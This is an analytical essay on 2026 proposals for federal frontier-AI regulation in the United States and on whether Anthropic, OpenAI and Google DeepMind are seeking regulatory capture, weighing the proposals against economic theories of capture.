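Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) was stricter. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of it. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue. The framework also proposes ways for the government to block a dangerous model, directly or through a court. Amodei compared this to the testing of aircraft. To stop developers from shopping for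 lenient evaluators, officials could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as in the Gujarat experiment.

Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Under the framework, obeying federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits.

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a third plan, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI developers would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, developers would have to pass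 them to sell frontier models in the United States. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day.

By then, rogue agents had made regulation a more urgent subject. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported on 29 July that Altman now supported legislation to slow AI development. In September Lehane called for mandatory national rules for the few laboratories building the most capable systems, but not for startups. Until Congress acted, he said, states should adopt similar laws that it could later write into federal law, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

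### Anthropic's draft and its second thoughts

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to halt a model, and could succeed only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

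Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, lists further weaknesses:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.
- The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but the bill didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
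- The bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, though he preferred the draft's security rules and its provisions on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would narrow the parts of the draft that override state laws. He noted that the draft also let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, welcomed that provision but still thought the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

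On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles that went well beyond the draft. He called for risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, and for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Evaluators would get the same access as employees. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The government could block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies could still be sued, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

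Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, named five principles for AI rules at a favourable time, because Democrats who want AI legislation will control Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He has promised to make the principles one of his top priorities, but Anthropic hasn't yet supported a federal bill that contains them.

### The charge of capture

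David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming startups. When Amodei published his June 2026 plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that it would revive claims that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

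Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing towards "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy here with the government". He objected to people close to the two companies funding groups that campaign for stricter rules. As Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) points out, Lonsdale is an Anthropic investor. His warning is more credible because the rules he was criticising might increase the value of his own shares. But he was also among the first announced backers of Leading the Future, and his venture firm invests in young companies that might have to comply with such rules.

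People who want more regulation also make this charge. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (The New Republic, 2026), Noah called Trump a fool for rejecting rules but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who warn that Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They think nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might be. If so, tests would protect developers' reputations more than they protected the public.

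### Three replies

Defenders of the companies reply first that small firms are exempt. Amodei made this point in answer to Sacks, citing SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and adding that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is in the text of the law, so SB 53 doesn't force small startups to write safety frameworks, as some critics claim. But the exemption doesn't rule out indirect effects, such as customers preferring a supplier with an audit report.

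The second reply is that the rules bind the companies that support them. This is also formally true, since OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold. But both companies had already published safety frameworks, so a law that requires one adds little to what they were doing. Outsiders could test this reply by comparing what each company did in the year before a law took effect with what the law required.

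The third reply is that delays cost the companies revenue. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that, less than two weeks after its shares began trading on Nasdaq, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If, for example, a new model would add $50 million a week to a developer's profit, a six-week delay would cost the developer $300 million, and more if customers left for a rival in the meantime. A law that delayed every rival equally would prevent the loss of customers but not the $300 million loss.

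Outsiders can check whether Anthropic starts training in January, but not how early it would have started otherwise or how much profit it gave up. Anthropic also plans to wait only 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait is reasonable for a company whose rivals aren't waiting, but it means Anthropic hasn't yet shown it will accept the full cost.

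Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wants someone to write a bill that does everything Amodei's essays recommend, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it. In Common Dreams, he notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was the October draft, which did little of what the essays recommend. He predicts that the company will resist strong bills in practice, but says he would love to be wrong.

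### Research on capture in AI

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how many experts mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Experts who mentioned it |
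|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding researchers | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture, in which officials defer to the companies' status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These are experts' opinions, so they show where to look for capture but not how often it succeeds. They suggest looking beyond campaign spending, because a company that persuades officials to worry about bioweapons and ignore hiring software may not need to lobby against rules on hiring software.

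The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) that AI safety rules are vulnerable to capture because companies can use the government's power to enrich themselves at the public's expense. He bases this argument on theory and the history of other industries, not on measurements of any AI law.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) maps how companies interfere in AI policy and how governments go along with it. This kind of mapping can show that a tactic is common, but not what the law would have been without it. Estimating that would require something like Stigler's comparison of the states, with enough AI laws to separate the effect of lobbying from other influences.

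### The proposals and the predicted signs

The proposals differ on the features that the theories treat as signs of self-interest:

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who can stop a model | Open and foreign models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developers above a level of capability | A licensing agency | Small open-source projects spared | — |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with large revenue or research spending | An agency or a court | Developers report attempts to copy their models | Override only for a rigorous federal law, and then narrowly |
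| Hassabis, July 2026 | Frontier developers, but not startups or universities | An industry-funded body, once its tests become compulsory | Covered if they are at the frontier | — |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A few leading laboratories | Not specified; in June OpenAI opposed prior approval | Opposes using safety rules to restrict open models | States act until Congress does |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier developers | A federal court | — | Override the state frontier laws |
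| Amodei, November 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | The government | Tighter chip controls on China and tougher action against copying | Federal minimum, with stricter state rules allowed |

On Salop and Scheffman's account, incumbents should oppose exemptions for small rivals, but the proposals include them. Anthropic's test of research spending could still raise a rival's costs, however. Its framework would cover a laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year on research but earned only $100 million, while the state laws would exempt that laboratory from their heavier duties. Such a laboratory might be a serious challenger, but it could also have a dangerous model and little money to compensate victims. A company that feared a race and one that wanted to burden its challengers could both have proposed this test.

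Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will ask for control over entry. Altman's licensing proposal fits well, but OpenAI later dropped it. Of the current proposals, Hassabis's compulsory test comes closest, because a developer that failed it couldn't sell its model in the United States. Amodei's waiting period fits less well. It would apply when a company uses a powerful new model to speed up its own research, so it would hold back the leading developers most.

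Treatment of open models and foreign rivals is a more telling sign. Open models compete with paid ones, often at a much lower price. Hassabis would test those at the frontier, which has a good safety reason because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, and that safety policy shouldn't become a way to restrict them. (OpenAI releases some open models itself.)

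Amodei wants the government to act against distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He also wants it to stop shipments of advanced chips to China and prevent companies there from using data centres remotely. These measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors directly, as Salop and Scheffman would predict, while costing Anthropic very little. They could also keep dangerous abilities away from companies that don't follow American safety rules.

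An exemption from antitrust law could help companies raise prices as well as improve safety. Hassabis's body might coordinate a slowdown, and Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026) explains that the body would need a basis in law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of forming a cartel. FINRA has such a basis, and a federal agency must approve its rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies shouldn't make rules for everyone. Requiring a public agency to approve each rule, and limiting the exemption to safety, would answer part of his objection.

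Overriding state laws is the clearest sign of corrosive capture, but only if the federal law is weaker than the laws it replaces. A single national rule can save companies money, particularly small firms that can't afford to follow several sets of rules. Under Anthropic's October draft, the states would have lost their frontier laws and the Commerce Department couldn't have strengthened the federal ones, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress. Under Amodei's November principles, a state that found a new danger could act on it.

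### What motives can't settle

A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Suppose a developer backs a mandatory waiting period only because it will shift $100 million in profit from a rival to itself. The wait also prevents $500 million of expected harm and costs customers $200 million in delayed products. The $100 million is a transfer between the companies, so society gains $300 million. If the wait prevented only $50 million of harm, society would lose $150 million, even if the developer's concern for safety was sincere.

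Companies can write bad rules even when they are sincere. Amodei says that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, it is likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little. The figure is probably rhetorical, but it describes a company that had every reason to get its own list right.

A company's motive can be hard to identify, as with the weak blocking power in Anthropic's October draft. Mowshowitz thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it wanted enforcement against everyone. In Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock suggests more generously that someone who took safety seriously might still limit these powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry, as the Trump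 administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA.

A company's motives can still help legislators decide what to check. Developers know much more than legislators about what safety work costs, so legislators should seek a second opinion on any figure that helps the company supplying it. They should do the same for clauses that protect a company more than the public. Congress could fix the one-sided instruction to the court in Anthropic's draft by having the court also consider the harm a model might do if it stayed in use, even if Congress didn't know why Anthropic had left that out.
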